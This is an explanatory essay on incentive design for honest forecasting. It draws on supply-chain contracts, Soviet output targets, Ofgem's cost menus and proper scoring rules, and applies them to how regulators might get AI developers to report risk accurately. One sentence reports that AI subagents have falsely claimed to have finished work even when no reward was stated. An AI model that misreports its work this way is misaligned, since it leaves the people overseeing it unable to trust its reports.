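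The experiment used imaginary balls with a coloured shell, which the reporter could see, and a coloured core, which represented the event to forecast. The shell always matched the core if the ball came from an informative urn, but gave no clue to the core if it came from an uninformative one. The ball was equally likely to come from either urn, and neither player knew which. The reporter announced a colour, and the evaluator then saw the core and estimated how likely it was that the urn was informative. The reporter earned more the higher this estimate was. A reporter who saw an orange shell could announce either colour, but one who saw blue had to announce blue.

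When six cores in ten were blue, an orange shell meant a two-thirds chance of an orange core. A reporter who saw orange would then do best to say so, provided that the evaluator trusted reporters to be truthful. When eight in ten were blue, an orange shell still left a 57% chance of a blue core, so a reporter who saw orange and said so would probably look uninformed. As the theory predicts, fewer reporters planned to be truthful when eight in ten were blue (37%) than when six in ten were (49%). But even in the six-in-ten case, where honesty could have been an equilibrium, reporters planned to misreport about half the time.

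Lack of trust seems to be part of the reason. If evaluators assume that reporters always announce blue, they learn nothing from hearing "blue" and leave their estimate at 50%. An orange announcement earns an estimate of 67% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. When six in ten cores are blue, a reporter who has seen an orange shell would average 44% by announcing orange, which is less than the 50% for announcing blue. When Meloso and colleagues replaced the human evaluators with a computer that always believed reporters, the share of truthful plans rose from 49% to about 66%. A computer that started out unsure and learned from experience made no difference.

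Individuals also differed widely. About 41% of reporters mostly misreported in both conditions, while 30% were mostly truthful in both, even when the truth was likely to cost them money. The truthful reporters resemble the honest manufacturers in the forecast experiments. A receiver who cannot tell which kind of reporter they face will still discount what all of them report.

### Do these conditions hold for AI developers?

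None of these experiments involved an AI developer, so applying their results to one is an inference. In *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain*, Ren (2003) concluded that honest sharing is most likely when an industry is stable, companies value long relationships, and exaggeration is fairly easy to detect. The frontier AI industry only partly meets these conditions.

A regulator deals with a few large developers repeatedly, so the developers have some reason to protect their credibility. But if a developer believes the next model or two will decide who wins the race, it will care less about being believed afterwards. A regulator's threat to ignore a developer's reports also works only if honest reports usually lead to lighter treatment than the developer would get without them.

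There may also be too few outcomes to check a developer's reports against, and for catastrophes there will be hardly any. Suppose a developer says that a type of safeguard failure happens in 10% of releases, when the true figure is 30%. If the regulator withdraws its trust after five or more failures in 20 releases, it will catch this developer 76% of the time and wrongly punish an honest one 4% of the time. With only five releases, withdrawing trust after three or more failures catches the developer 16% of the time. New models also differ from old ones, so the regulator may not know what failure rate to expect from an honest company.

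The stakes differ even more. In the replication, 3,300 experimental dollars were worth one US dollar. A Cornell manufacturer with a forecast of 250 claimed 287 on average, and would have gained at most about 52 cents by claiming 400. We can't conclude from people passing up such sums that a company would pass up months of sales. Many people also contribute to a company's report, and the engineer who would feel bad about a false estimate may not be the person who signs it. We also can't assume that AI subagents share this human reluctance to lie, since agents have falsely claimed to have completed work even when no reward was stated.

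In the experiments, suppliers cooperated less when idle capacity cost them more. Regulators have more to lose from misplaced trust, because a false reassurance about a catastrophic risk would do far more harm than idle capacity. A regulator can reduce the potential harm by requiring basic safeguards whatever the developer reports, and relying on the report only for decisions it can later reverse.

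The urn experiment points to another difficulty, which arises because AI disasters are rare. Suppose that 10% of models have a serious danger, and that an evaluator's test is equally likely to be perfect or worthless, with a worthless test raising the alarm half the time at random. An alarm then raises the chance of danger from 10% to 25%, which the regulator would want to know. But the model is still probably harmless, so an evaluator who mainly wants to look competent would rather keep quiet. Even if the danger is real, the evaluator may seem to have raised a false alarm once the developer heeds the warning and fixes the problem.

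Reputation should therefore work best for claims that evaluators can check often, such as what a model can do or how easily outsiders can break its safeguards. A regulator could keep a separate score for each kind of claim. It should be cautious about trusting a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk because of a good score on checkable claims, since a developer that wanted to distort that estimate would have good reason to report the checkable claims accurately.

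## Contracts that make a forecast costly to inflate

A buyer can make its forecast believable by agreeing to lose money if the forecast turns out too high. This works even when a good record can't help, because the buyer deals with the supplier only once or nobody can score its forecasts. Lariviere and Cachon worked out which agreements make a forecast believable.

### Firm commitments and options

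In the model, the buyer knows whether its market is strong or weak and offers the supplier a contract along with a forecast. If the supplier accepts, it builds capacity, and the buyer places its final order after learning the demand.

The contract can include two kinds of advance order. A *firm commitment* obliges the buyer to pay for a set number of units even if it doesn't need them. An *option* gives the buyer the right to buy a unit later at a fixed price, in return for a smaller payment now. The buyer loses that payment if it never uses the option.

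A sensible supplier ignores the spoken forecast and looks at the contract. If a weak buyer would gain by offering the same terms as a strong one, the supplier learns nothing from them. A strong buyer therefore has to offer terms that would be a bad deal for a weak one. Economists call this *signalling*, in which the informed party proves its type by a costly act.

### An order for 8.3 extra units

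Suppose demand will be either 50 or 100 units. The chance that it will be 100 is 80% for a strong buyer and 20% for a weak one, and the two kinds of buyer are equally common. Each unit sells for $10, of which the buyer pays the supplier $6. Each unit of capacity costs the supplier $4. There are no other costs, and unsold units are worthless.

The first 50 units will sell in any case, so the supplier only has to decide whether to build another 50. Each extra unit costs $4 and brings in $6 only if demand is 100, so its expected revenue is $4.80 with a strong buyer and $1.20 with a weak one. The supplier would therefore build 100 units for a buyer it knew was strong and 50 for one it knew was weak. When it cannot tell which it has, it expects only $3 from each extra unit, so it builds 50 for every buyer.

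The buyer makes $4 on each sale. Another 50 units of capacity are worth $160 to a strong buyer (50 × $4 × 0.8) and $40 to a weak one (50 × $4 × 0.2). Both would like the extra capacity, so both would claim to be strong, and the claim would not distinguish one from the other.

Suppose a buyer backs its claim with a non-refundable order for m units beyond the first 50. If demand turns out to be 50, it pays $6 for each of the m unused units. This happens to a weak buyer 80% of the time, so the order costs it an average of $4.80 per extra unit. That cost reaches $40 when m is about 8.3, and a slightly larger order makes it unprofitable for a weak buyer to pose as strong. The same order costs a strong buyer only $10 on average, because its demand is low only 20% of the time. In return, the strong buyer gets capacity worth $160 to it. The supplier's expected profit also rises, from $100 to $150.

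A strong buyer could prove itself in other ways, but they cost it more:

| What the buyer offers | Average cost to a weak buyer | Average cost to a strong buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Firm order for 8.3 extra units | $40 | $10 |
| Lump-sum payment of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| $0.67 more for every unit it buys | $40 | $60 |
| Firm order for all 50 extra units | $240 | $60 |

The higher price costs a strong buyer more than a weak one because a strong buyer expects to purchase more units. In the example above, the buyer gets no additional capacity for the extra money, because the supplier is already building all that anyone could use. Price increases work better in Lariviere and Cachon's own model, where demand can take many values and a higher price also persuades the supplier to build more. There, a strong buyer that has already chosen its best price loses almost nothing by raising it slightly.

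If the buyer places a firm order for all 50 extra units, the buyer takes over the risk and the supplier no longer needs to believe the forecast. This is safe but expensive. The smaller order leads the supplier to believe the forecast and willingly take most of the risk.

Chen (2001), in *Information Sharing and Supply Chain Coordination*, sets out the two conditions that a strong buyer's contract must meet. A weak buyer must earn no more by copying it than by admitting to be weak. A strong buyer must earn at least as much from it as from the best contract it could offer to a supplier that thought it was weak. In the example, that best alternative is the firm order for all 50 extra units, which leaves the strong buyer with $300. The conditions are then

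weak buyer: 240 − 4.8m ≤ 200

strong buyer: 360 − 1.2m ≥ 300

Any firm order between 8.3 and 50 extra units satisfies both conditions, and the strong buyer chooses the smallest. Weak buyers offer the same contract as they would if the supplier could see their forecasts, so strong buyers, who have no reason to hide their forecasts, bear the whole cost of proving them.

How high this cost is depends on how different the two kinds of buyer are. When the penalty is only just large enough to deter a false report,

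cost to an honest reporter = gain from a false report × (chance that an honest reporter pays ÷ chance that a false reporter pays).

In the example this is $40 × 0.2/0.8, or $10. If a strong buyer had a 70% chance of high demand and a weak buyer 50%, instead of 80% and 20%, the weak buyer would gain $100 by posing as strong. To deter this, the firm order would have to rise to 33 extra units, which would cost a strong buyer $60 on average, against a gain of $140. It is hard to tell two buyers with nearly the same prospects apart with any penalty that depends on demand.

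A strong buyer also has no reason to make a costly commitment if the supplier would build 100 units without it. This would happen if more than 78% of buyers were strong, because the average chance of high demand would then be above two thirds. Weak buyers would benefit from being mistaken for strong ones.

### When the supplier can build less than it promised

So far only the buyer has made a binding promise. Lariviere and Cachon also distinguish contracts by how tightly they bind the supplier. Under *forced compliance*, the supplier must build the capacity the contract specifies. Under *voluntary compliance*, it can build less if that is more profitable. A buyer often cannot check how much capacity the supplier has built, because capacity depends on staffing, production schedules and the share of faulty parts.

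Options work well under forced compliance. Suppose the supplier insists on an expected profit of at least $100, which is what it earns from a weak buyer on the usual terms. A strong buyer could purchase 100 options at $3.20 each and pay another $2 for each unit it takes. It would expect to earn $400, and the supplier would earn its $100. A weak buyer can earn $200 on the usual terms but would earn only $160 with this contract, because it would pay for many options it never used. The strong buyer gives up no profit to make its forecast credible, since it could not have earned more even if the supplier had seen the forecast.

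The same contract fails under voluntary compliance. The supplier keeps the $320 it collected for the options whether or not it builds anything, and each unit it builds costs $4 and brings in at most another $2, so it would build nothing if breaking the contract had no consequences. A penalty of just over $3 for each unit that the buyer orders and the supplier cannot deliver would be enough to make it build all 100. With a smaller penalty, the supplier might gamble on low demand, because the buyer discovers a shortage in the second 50 units only when demand is high.

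With voluntary compliance, the buyer can influence capacity only through what the supplier expects to earn on the final order. The buyer can still use a wholesale price or a firm commitment to buy a minimum quantity, such as the commitment to 8.3 extra units. Once the supplier believes the forecast, building 100 units is its most profitable choice, though the commitment does not force it to build that many.

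Some contracts bind both sides. *Supplier Commitment and Production Decisions Under a Forecast-Commitment Contract* studies one in which the customer gives a forecast, the supplier promises a quantity in response, and the customer's minimum order depends on both numbers. A customer that inflates its forecast may therefore have to buy more.

Honest forecasts do not guarantee the right amount of capacity. In the report's first example, where an ordinary market needs between 100 and 200 units, a well-informed supplier builds 160, but the two companies' combined profit would be highest with 184. The supplier builds fewer because it pays for all of the idle capacity but earns only $10 of the $25 that the companies together earn on each unit sold. Firm commitments can also be wasteful. When units cost money to make, a supplier may make some that nobody needs, so companies that shared all their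 information would have no use for such a commitment.

### Advance purchases and reserved capacity

In the contracts described so far, the informed buyer proposes the terms. The supplier can also propose them and learn from what the buyer accepts, which economists call *screening*. *Strategic Commitments for an Optimal Capacity Decision Under Asymmetric Forecast Information* (Özer and Wei, 2006) compares a contract of each type. Under the *advance purchase* contract, the buyer signals its forecast by placing a firm order before the supplier secures capacity, much as in the 8.3-unit example. Under the *capacity reservation* contract, the buyer pays a fee to reserve capacity, and the supplier infers the forecast from how much the buyer reserves.

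Using the same numbers, suppose the supplier will build 50 units without a fee but charges a reservation fee to guarantee 100. A weak buyer will pay at most $40 for the guarantee and a strong buyer up to $160, so only the strong buyer will pay a fee between those amounts. A supplier that sets the fee will choose one close to $160, which leaves the strong buyer hardly better off than if nobody had believed its forecast. With the advance purchase, the strong buyer keeps $150 of the $160. Both contracts reveal the forecast and lead to the same capacity, but in each the company that sets the terms keeps most of the benefit.

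Özer and Wei found that the choice between the two contracts depends largely on how much more the buyer knows than the supplier, and on the profit margin after allowing for risk. They also showed that combining an advance purchase with a suitable payback agreement can lead the supplier to build the amount that maximises the companies' combined profit, even though only the buyer knows the forecast.

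Paying the supplier for idle capacity can make the buyer's forecast credible. In the ordinary market of the first example, the supplier would build 160 units and the buyer wants 200. If the buyer paid the supplier $2.86 for every unit of capacity left idle, the supplier would want to build 184. The buyer would now lose money on idle capacity, so it would also want 184. It would then have no reason to inflate its forecast, and the supplier could believe it. The supplier would have to prove that the idle capacity existed, though, or it could collect money for machines it had never installed. *Competition and Cooperation in a Two-Stage Supply Chain with Demand Forecasts* likewise uses a transfer payment to align the two companies' incentives, and finds that without one, sharing forecasts can hurt either company or even the two combined.

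### Paying for the forecast itself

All of these contracts assume that the buyer already has a good forecast. Often the buyer has to spend money to get one, and it may not bother if it can return whatever it fails to sell. *Inducing Forecast Revelation through Restricted Returns* (Lariviere, 2002) describes how IBM dealt with this when it launched a line of laptops. IBM offered some resellers a special allocation if they accepted harsh penalties for returns and cancellations, but they could still buy laptops on the usual lenient terms. IBM hoped that the resellers' choices would reveal real demand.

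To see why this might work, suppose a retailer's demand is equally likely to be 50 or 100 units. Each unit sells for $10 and costs the supplier $4 to make. If the retailer pays $6 per unit and can return unsold units for a full refund, it orders 100 and earns $300 on average. It would earn the same if it knew the demand in advance, so it has no reason to forecast. On average it returns 25 units, wasting the $100 the supplier spent to make them.

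The supplier now adds a second offer of $5 a unit with no returns. A retailer that learns its exact demand earns $375 on these terms, before the cost of forecasting. One that orders without forecasting earns only $250, so it stays with the lenient terms. The discount attracts retailers that forecast, but only if forecasting costs them less than $75. If forecasting costs $90, the supplier has to cut the price to $4.80 to attract them. The supplier will never pay for a forecast that costs more than the $100 of waste it prevents.

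Lariviere's model has the same structure. The supplier cannot see whether a retailer is able to forecast cheaply, whether it has done so or what it has learned. A retailer that forecasts gets a lower price but stricter return terms, and the contract must leave it enough profit to cover the cost of forecasting. In his numerical example, where average demand is 1,000 units, forecasting raises the supplier and retailer's combined profit from $552 to $3,609 before subtracting that cost.

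Lariviere compared two ways of restricting returns. A *buy-back* gives the retailer a partial refund on any number of units, while *quantity flexibility* gives a full refund on a limited number. A buy-back that leads retailers to order the efficient quantity also gives every retailer the same share of the combined profit, however uncertain its demand is. All retailers therefore prefer the buy-back that gives them the largest share, and the supplier learns nothing from their choice. To separate retailers that forecast from those that don't, the supplier has to accept some inefficiency, for example by offering non-forecasters such generous returns that they order too much.

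Quantity flexibility can separate retailers that forecast from those that don't without any such loss, but the supplier usually earns less from it. A retailer that forecasts can profit a lot from the contract meant for non-forecasters, so the supplier has to pay it to choose the contract meant for forecasters. Buy-backs raised the supplier's profit by 5% to 10% in some of Lariviere's cases, and quantity flexibility did better only when forecasting was very expensive.

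Contracts can also reward forecasting too much. *Do Firms Invest in Forecasting Efficiently?* (Shin and Tunca, 2010) found that under common pricing schemes, competing retailers spend more on forecasting than is good for the supply chain as a whole. They spend even more if they can see what their rivals spend.

### Would the same commitments work for AI developers?

A commitment reveals the truth only if a false reporter would lose more by making it than they would gain by being believed, while an honest reporter would lose less than they would gain. A lump-sum payment could meet both conditions in the supply chain because extra capacity was worth four times as much to a strong buyer as to a weak one.

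An AI developer with a dangerous model may gain as much from a reassuring report as one with a safe model, since both want to release early. In that case, a commitment that burdens both equally won't show which model is safe, so the commitment must hurt a false reporter more than an honest one. Applying this principle to AI is again an inference.

Suppose avoiding a long safety review is worth $100 million to a developer. Its model has a 2% chance of a serious failure within a year if it is fairly safe, and 20% if it is dangerous. A fee would have to reach $100 million to deter either kind of developer from skipping the review, and at that level it would deter both.

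A *bond* works better. The developer deposits money and loses it if a specified failure occurs. If the bond costs a developer with a dangerous model $100 million on average, it costs a developer whose model is a tenth as likely to cause the failure only $10 million. Rarer failures require larger bonds to keep the average loss the same. Both sides must also be able to agree on whether the failure happened and whether the model caused it.

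Even a well-designed bond reveals only what the developer believes. An overconfident developer will post it, just as an overconfident buyer will place a firm order. The developer may also prefer not to find out whether its model is dangerous. Suppose it thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a $20 million test would settle the question. If it posts the bond without testing, the bond costs it $55 million on average, leaving it $45 million ahead. If it tests first and posts the bond only when the model is safe, it comes out $25 million ahead on average, so it will skip the test. To make testing worthwhile, the bond would have to cost a developer with a dangerous model $140 million on average instead of $100 million. As with Lariviere's retailers, terms just strict enough to make an informed party honest may not give an uninformed one enough reason to investigate.

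A developer has little reason to post a bond if the regulator would let most models through anyway, just as a strong buyer has little reason to prove itself in a market where nearly all buyers are strong. A regulator that can still impose the full review after taking the bond is like a supplier under voluntary compliance. Developers will post bonds only if they expect the regulator to relax its rules once it believes them, or if the law requires the regulator to do so, perhaps through a menu of terms.

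*Accepted liability* means the developer agrees to pay for harm beyond what the law already requires. It passes the test for the same reason as a bond, because a developer with a dangerous model expects to pay more than one with a safe model. Like the payment for idle capacity, it also shrinks the bias, since the developer now has more to lose from weak safeguards. But it stops working when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A company worth $10 billion risks no more by accepting liability for $1 trillion of damage than for $10 billion. Liability that the law imposes on every developer may still encourage caution, but it isn't a signal, because developers don't choose it.

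*Prepaid safeguards*, such as extra security or monitoring that a developer pays for before release, are poor evidence that a model is safe. Suppose they cost $30 million and halve the chance of a failure that would cost the developer $200 million. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of failure, the safeguards save its developer $20 million on average, so their net cost is $10 million. If a safer model has a 2% chance, they save only $2 million, so their net cost is $28 million. The safeguards therefore cost a developer who honestly claims its model is safe more than one who claims it falsely, but they would be good evidence only if they cost the dishonest developer more. They still reduce the danger, so a regulator may want them anyway.

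They can, however, support the opposite claim, that a model is dangerous. If a warning brings $20 million of publicity or government help, a developer would still buy these safeguards if its model really were dangerous, but not if it were exaggerating. Buying them could therefore help a developer answer the charge that its warnings are marketing.

With a *conditional pause*, a developer promises to stop training or withdraw a model if a specified event occurs, such as an outside evaluator finding a dangerous capability. A developer expects to lose more from this promise if its model is likely to trigger the pause, so its willingness to make the promise can help distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. If the developer runs the test itself, it can choose one that is unlikely to trigger the pause, and it then risks little by making the promise.

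The cost of a pause also varies between companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose a pause would cost the leading developer $1 billion and a lagging one $50 million, and each has a dangerous model with a 20% chance of triggering a pause. If promising to pause would gain each company $100 million, the lagging developer would promise because its expected loss is only $10 million, but the leader would not because its expected loss is $200 million. A regulator that does not know what a pause would cost a company cannot tell how much the company's promise reveals about safety.

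The developer must also actually carry out the pause. Taylor and Plambeck (2007), in *Simple Relational Contracts to Motivate Capacity Investment*, observe that suppliers commit production to a buyer's soft orders only to the extent that they find those orders credible. A developer's public pledge to pause deserves the same skepticism if the company could break it with few consequences.

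## Menus, bonuses and scoring rules that reward accurate forecasts

A firm order penalizes a buyer for forecasting too much, but some reporters gain by forecasting too little. A factory manager wants a low output target, and an AI developer wants a low estimate of the danger from its model. A receiver can discourage errors in both directions by paying more the closer a forecast is to the actual outcome.

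### A bonus that rises with the target

Soviet planners gave each enterprise an output target and paid a bonus for meeting it, so managers tried to convince planners that they could produce very little. A reform that began in 1971 let each enterprise choose its own target and promised a larger bonus for a higher one. In *The new Soviet incentive model*, Weitzman (1976) worked out how a manager would respond.

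The manager states a target t and later produces y. Apart from a fixed sum, the bonus is

bt + a(y − t) if output reaches the target

bt − c(t − y) if output falls short

where a is less than b, and b is less than c. The manager earns b for each unit promised, earns only a for each unit above the target, and loses c for each missing unit. Official standards put a at least 30% below b, and c at least 30% above it.

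Suppose b is 10 roubles, a is 7 and c is 13, and the manager knows that the factory can produce exactly 100 units. The manager earns the most by truthfully reporting a target of 100, which pays 1,000 roubles. A target of 90 pays 900 plus 70 for the ten extra units, or 970. A target of 110 pays 1,100 minus 130 for the ten missing units, which is also 970.

Managers usually can't be certain. Raising the target by one unit gains b − a if output reaches the new target and loses c − b if it doesn't. The manager should keep raising the target until these balance on average, which happens when

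chance of falling short = (b − a)/(c − a).

At 7, 10 and 13 roubles, this chance is one half. If output is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120 units, the manager states 100. If the planners raise c to 22 roubles, the chance drops to 20% and the manager states 88. Both targets are honest, but 88 is the output that the manager is 80% sure of reaching, so a planner who took it for an average would expect too little.

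Planners can set a, b and c to get the forecast they need. Weitzman recommended setting b to the value of a unit promised in advance, a to the value of an unexpected unit, and c to the cost of a one-unit shortfall. A shortage of raw materials can stop many other factories, so raw-material producers should face a high c, which encourages them to state cautious targets.

Managers who dislike risk will state lower targets than the formula implies. Planners who don't know how cautious a manager is can conclude only that the target is at least as likely to be met as the formula implies. Managers who can make up a shortfall by working harder may state higher targets. Suppose a manager minds the extra work as much as losing 11 roubles a unit. The penalty is 13 roubles a unit, so the manager will state a target of 110 and always reach it.

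Weitzman thought the scheme was clever but had little evidence of how it worked in practice, beyond reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding it. He also assumed that an honest target would not lead to a harder one later. According to lecture slides from AUEB, a university in Athens, the scheme failed because honest targets did lead to harder ones.

### The energy regulator's menu

Weitzman suggested the same kind of scheme for government contracts, where a contractor knows more than the government about what a project will cost. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has a similar problem with the companies that run the gas and electricity networks. They are monopolies, so Ofgem sets an allowance for the spending they can charge to customers. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps part of the difference, so it has a reason to forecast high costs.

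From 2005, Ofgem tried to counter this with a menu called the Information Quality Incentive. It estimated each company's efficient costs and compared the company's forecast with that estimate. According to Ofgem's *Guide to the RIIO-ED1 electricity distribution price control* (2017), a forecast close to Ofgem's estimate earned the company an upfront reward and a larger share of any savings. Ofgem set the allowance by giving its own estimate 75% of the weight and the company's forecast 25%.

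Suppose Ofgem's estimate was £100 million and a transmission company, which runs the long-distance part of a network, forecast £120 million. The company got an allowance of £105 million, paid a penalty of £0.25 million and kept 45% of any savings. If it then spent £100 million, it gained 45% of £5 million minus the penalty, or £2 million. The full matrix appears in Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), and these are some of its entries, in millions of pounds:

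| Actual spending | Forecast of 100 | Forecast of 120 | Forecast of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +2.5 | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| 120 | −7.5 | −7.0 | −7.5 |
| 140 | −17.5 | −16.0 | −15.5 |

In each row, the company does best if its forecast matches its spending, but a false forecast costs it very little. A company that spends £100 million loses £0.5 million by forecasting £120 million. The cost grows with the square of the error, so a £10 million exaggeration costs about £0.12 million and a £40 million one costs £2 million.

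In the price controls that began in 2013, Ofgem found that the companies' forecasts still exceeded expected spending, by between 1% and 23% depending on the sector and group of companies. Exaggeration explains only part of this gap. *Review of the RIIO Framework and RIIO-1 Performance* (2018), which Ofgem commissioned from the consultancy CEPA, found that companies had also become more efficient and that labour and material prices had moved in their favour.

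Ofgem nevertheless proposed dropping the menu. The main reason given in its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2018) was that the menu works only if companies cannot influence Ofgem's own estimate. Suppose a company that will spend £100 million forecasts £120 million, and this persuades Ofgem to raise its estimate from £100 million to £102 million. Under the same matrix, the company would gain about £3.1 million, compared with £2.5 million for an honest forecast, so even this small influence would outweigh the penalty for an inflated forecast. CEPA thought this was a particular problem in transmission, where Ofgem assessed projects one by one and had few other companies to compare them with.

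Ofgem also suspected that companies feared losses more than they valued equal gains. Suppose a company might spend either £100 million or £140 million. Under the matrix, forecasting £140 million loses it £2 million if it spends £100 million, but saves it £2 million if it spends £140 million. A cautious company may choose the higher forecast even if both outcomes are equally likely. Ofgem had seen no evidence that companies paid their staff for accurate forecasts, so the staff who wrote them may have had no reason to care about the matrix.

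One network company disagreed because it thought the menu had produced better results than no incentive at all, and others said it would have worked better if Ofgem had shown them the design earlier. Ofgem still confirmed the decision in its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019). The water regulator, Ofwat, abandoned a similar menu after the competition authority concluded that it would have done little to make companies' forecasts more accurate.

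Ofgem now lets a company keep a larger share of savings the better Ofgem can estimate the costs without relying on the company. Its working figures were 50% for costs it could estimate with confidence and 15% for the rest, so a company with equal amounts of each would keep 32.5%. In electricity distribution, the economics consultancy Oxera (2021) reported a planned range of 15–50%, down from 53–58% for companies that had gone through the menu. The lower share limits what a company can gain from an inflated forecast that Ofgem cannot check. Two network companies objected that it also weakens the incentive to cut costs where costs are most uncertain and good management matters most.

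A separate Business Plan Incentive, which Oxera (2025) describes as still in use, rewards good plans. Ofgem first proposed a fixed penalty for any company whose forecast was more than 4% above Ofgem's own. One company pointed out that a business already above that threshold could then inflate its forecast further without a larger penalty. The version Ofgem adopted in 2019 set the penalty at 10% of the poorly justified costs that Ofgem removed, so a larger exaggeration led to a larger penalty.

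An AI regulator that rewarded developers for agreeing with its own risk estimates would probably have the same problem, because much of what it knows about a model comes from the developer. It would do better to compare the developer's forecasts with results the developer can't influence.

### Scoring a probability

A planner eventually sees a factory's output, but if a developer tells a regulator that a failure has a 10% chance of happening, the regulator sees only whether it happened. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment rule under which the forecaster still earns the most, on average, by stating its true belief.

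Some payment rules that look sensible lack this property. Suppose the regulator fines the developer in proportion to the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the failure happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 10%, reporting 10% gives an average gap of 0.18 and reporting 0% gives 0.10, so the developer pays less on average by denying any risk.

The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, fixes this by squaring the gap. For a true chance of 10%, the penalties are:

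| Stated chance | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0925 |
| 0% | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1000 |

In general, if the true chance is p and the forecaster states r, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The forecaster's report doesn't affect the first part, and the second part is smallest when r equals p. As in Ofgem's matrix, the penalty for a false report grows with the square of the error, so small distortions carry almost no penalty.

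### When a higher stated risk brings stricter rules

A scoring rule makes an honest forecast the best choice only if the forecaster cares about nothing but the score. A developer also cares about what the regulator does with its forecast. The arithmetic of the Brier score implies that this second interest can distort the forecast, though applying that result to AI developers is an inference.

Let k be the amount of money that the regulator attaches to one point of the Brier score, and let s be what the developer loses, through delays and safeguards, if its stated risk rises from 0 to 1. The developer's average loss is

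k[p(1 − p) + (r − p)²] + sr.

Raising r by a small amount changes this loss at a rate of 2k(r − p) + s. Setting the rate to zero gives the developer's best report:

r = p − s/(2k), or zero if that is negative.

Suppose each percentage point of stated risk costs the developer $1 million, so s is $100 million, and the regulator sets k at $1 billion. The developer then understates its risk by five percentage points, reporting 5% when the true risk is 10%, even though it would owe about $900 million if the failure happened. The regulator would have to raise k to $5 billion to shrink the distortion to one percentage point.

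A regulator that knows s can correct the report by adding the five points back. This works even if the developer expects it, because each extra point of stated risk still costs the developer the same amount. But every developer with a true risk of 5% or less will report zero, and the regulator cannot use those reports to tell their risks apart. The regulator is also unlikely to know s, because the cost of a delay varies between developers. If one developer loses $1 million per percentage point and another loses almost nothing, a report of 5% could mean a true risk of 10% from the first and about 5% from the second.

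The regulator could instead remove the bias by charging a fee that falls as the stated risk rises. In the example, a fee of $1 million for every percentage point below 100% would exactly offset the burden of stricter rules, and the developer would report honestly. However, the fee would cancel the benefit of lighter treatment, which gives developers a reason to make their models safer. The regulator would also still need to know s.

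Since safeguards change the risk itself, the regulator could ask for two forecasts, one with the safeguards and one without, and score only the one that applies. A developer could exploit this by truthfully forecasting a 10% risk without safeguards and falsely forecasting the same risk with them. The regulator would conclude that the safeguards are useless and not require them, so it would never score the false forecast. To penalize that forecast, the regulator would sometimes have to require safeguards that it believed to be useless.

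### Rare events

The Brier score gives a developer little reason to be accurate about small probabilities. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 and the developer reports 1 in 1,000. With the same k and s, this lie costs it an average of $81,000 in score and saves it $900,000 in regulatory burden. Its most profitable report would be zero. The regulator would have to raise k to $10 billion to get it to report even half of the true risk.

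The *logarithmic score*, also a proper scoring rule, handles small probabilities better. It charges the forecaster k × ln(1/q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is infinite if an event occurs that the forecaster called impossible, so a forecaster will never report zero for a real risk. With k at $1 billion and s at $100 million, a developer with a true risk of 1 in 100 would state about 0.91%, which is about one eleventh too low. It would understate any other small risk by about the same proportion.

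But like accepted liability, the score works only if the developer can pay. In this example, the developer would owe about $4.7 billion after a catastrophe if the true chance was 1 in 100, and about $7 billion if it was 1 in 1,000.

If the regulator can't collect such penalties, it could use scores as a track record instead, but it would need many events to tell accurate developers from inaccurate ones. Suppose one developer correctly reports a 10% risk and another reports the same risk as 5%. After a single event, the developer that understated the risk will have the better Brier score 90% of the time. After 100 independent events, it will still have the better score about one time in five.

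Scoring rules, like reputation, therefore work best for frequent events that someone else can measure. A developer could forecast what share of an outside team's attacks will get past its safeguards, or how many serious incidents its customers will report. An orchestrator could score a subagent's stated confidence on tasks whose answers it can check.

### Letting AI companies choose their rules

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, published in the Wall Street Journal in March 2026, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer proposes a menu of regulatory tracks. Companies would sort themselves by choosing a track, which makes the menu a form of screening, like a capacity reservation fee. Fryer sees the basic problem as one of hidden information: a regulator often cannot observe a company's costs, motives or daily behaviour, and the company takes advantage of this. He also says that companies he works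 with have abandoned hiring algorithms that were more meritocratic than human judgment because the legal risk was too high.

In a version with two tracks, a company can choose lighter rules but must give a certified auditor full access, or it can keep its secrets but must pay for all the harm it causes. A company with a safe model should have little to fear from the auditor, while one with a dangerous model should prefer to risk liability.

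Whether they sort themselves this way depends on the numbers. Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion of harm, and its chance is 0.2% for a safe model and 2% for a dangerous one. An audit costs the company $10 million, and the company pays a $300 million fine if the auditor flags its model. The auditor flags 80% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones.

| | Average cost with an audit | Average cost with full liability |
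|---|---|---|
| Safe model | $16 million | $20 million |
| Dangerous model | $250 million | $200 million |

The company with the safe model chooses the audit, and the one with the dangerous model chooses liability. The regulator learns each company's risk from its choice, without the company having to say anything about it.

The menu fails if the auditor misses too many dangerous models. If the auditor detects only 30% of them, the audit costs a company with a dangerous model $100 million on average, so the company chooses the audit, just as one with a safe model would. A fine above $633 million would deter it, but occasional false alarms would then make the audit too expensive for companies with safe models. With these numbers, the auditor must catch more than 38% of dangerous models for any fine to deter companies with dangerous models from choosing the audit without also deterring those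 with safe ones.

It also fails if companies can't pay for the harm. Suppose each company could pay only $2 billion of the $10 billion. Liability would then cost an average of $4 million for a company with a safe model, which is less than the audit, and $40 million for a company with a dangerous one. Both would choose liability, and the regulator would learn nothing. A menu that relies on liability is therefore more promising for harms such as unfair hiring decisions than for catastrophes.

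### Licences that only compliant companies want

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a menu of licences that lets companies bet on their own test results. An AI service provider pays a fixed fee to enter the market and picks a licence, which sets how much the provider may earn depending on how its model performs in tests. The regulator can see the model's behaviour in those tests but not its internal workings or how the provider trained it.

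The regulator wants providers to make money by entering if they obey a rule and lose money if they break it. Suppose the fee is 15 and a licence lets a provider earn 250 if it passes a test and nothing if it fails. A provider with a 6% chance of passing expects to earn 15, which only covers the fee. If every model that breaks the rule has at most that chance, and every model that obeys it has a better one, only the providers that obey the rule will gain by entering, and the regulator won't have to reject anyone.

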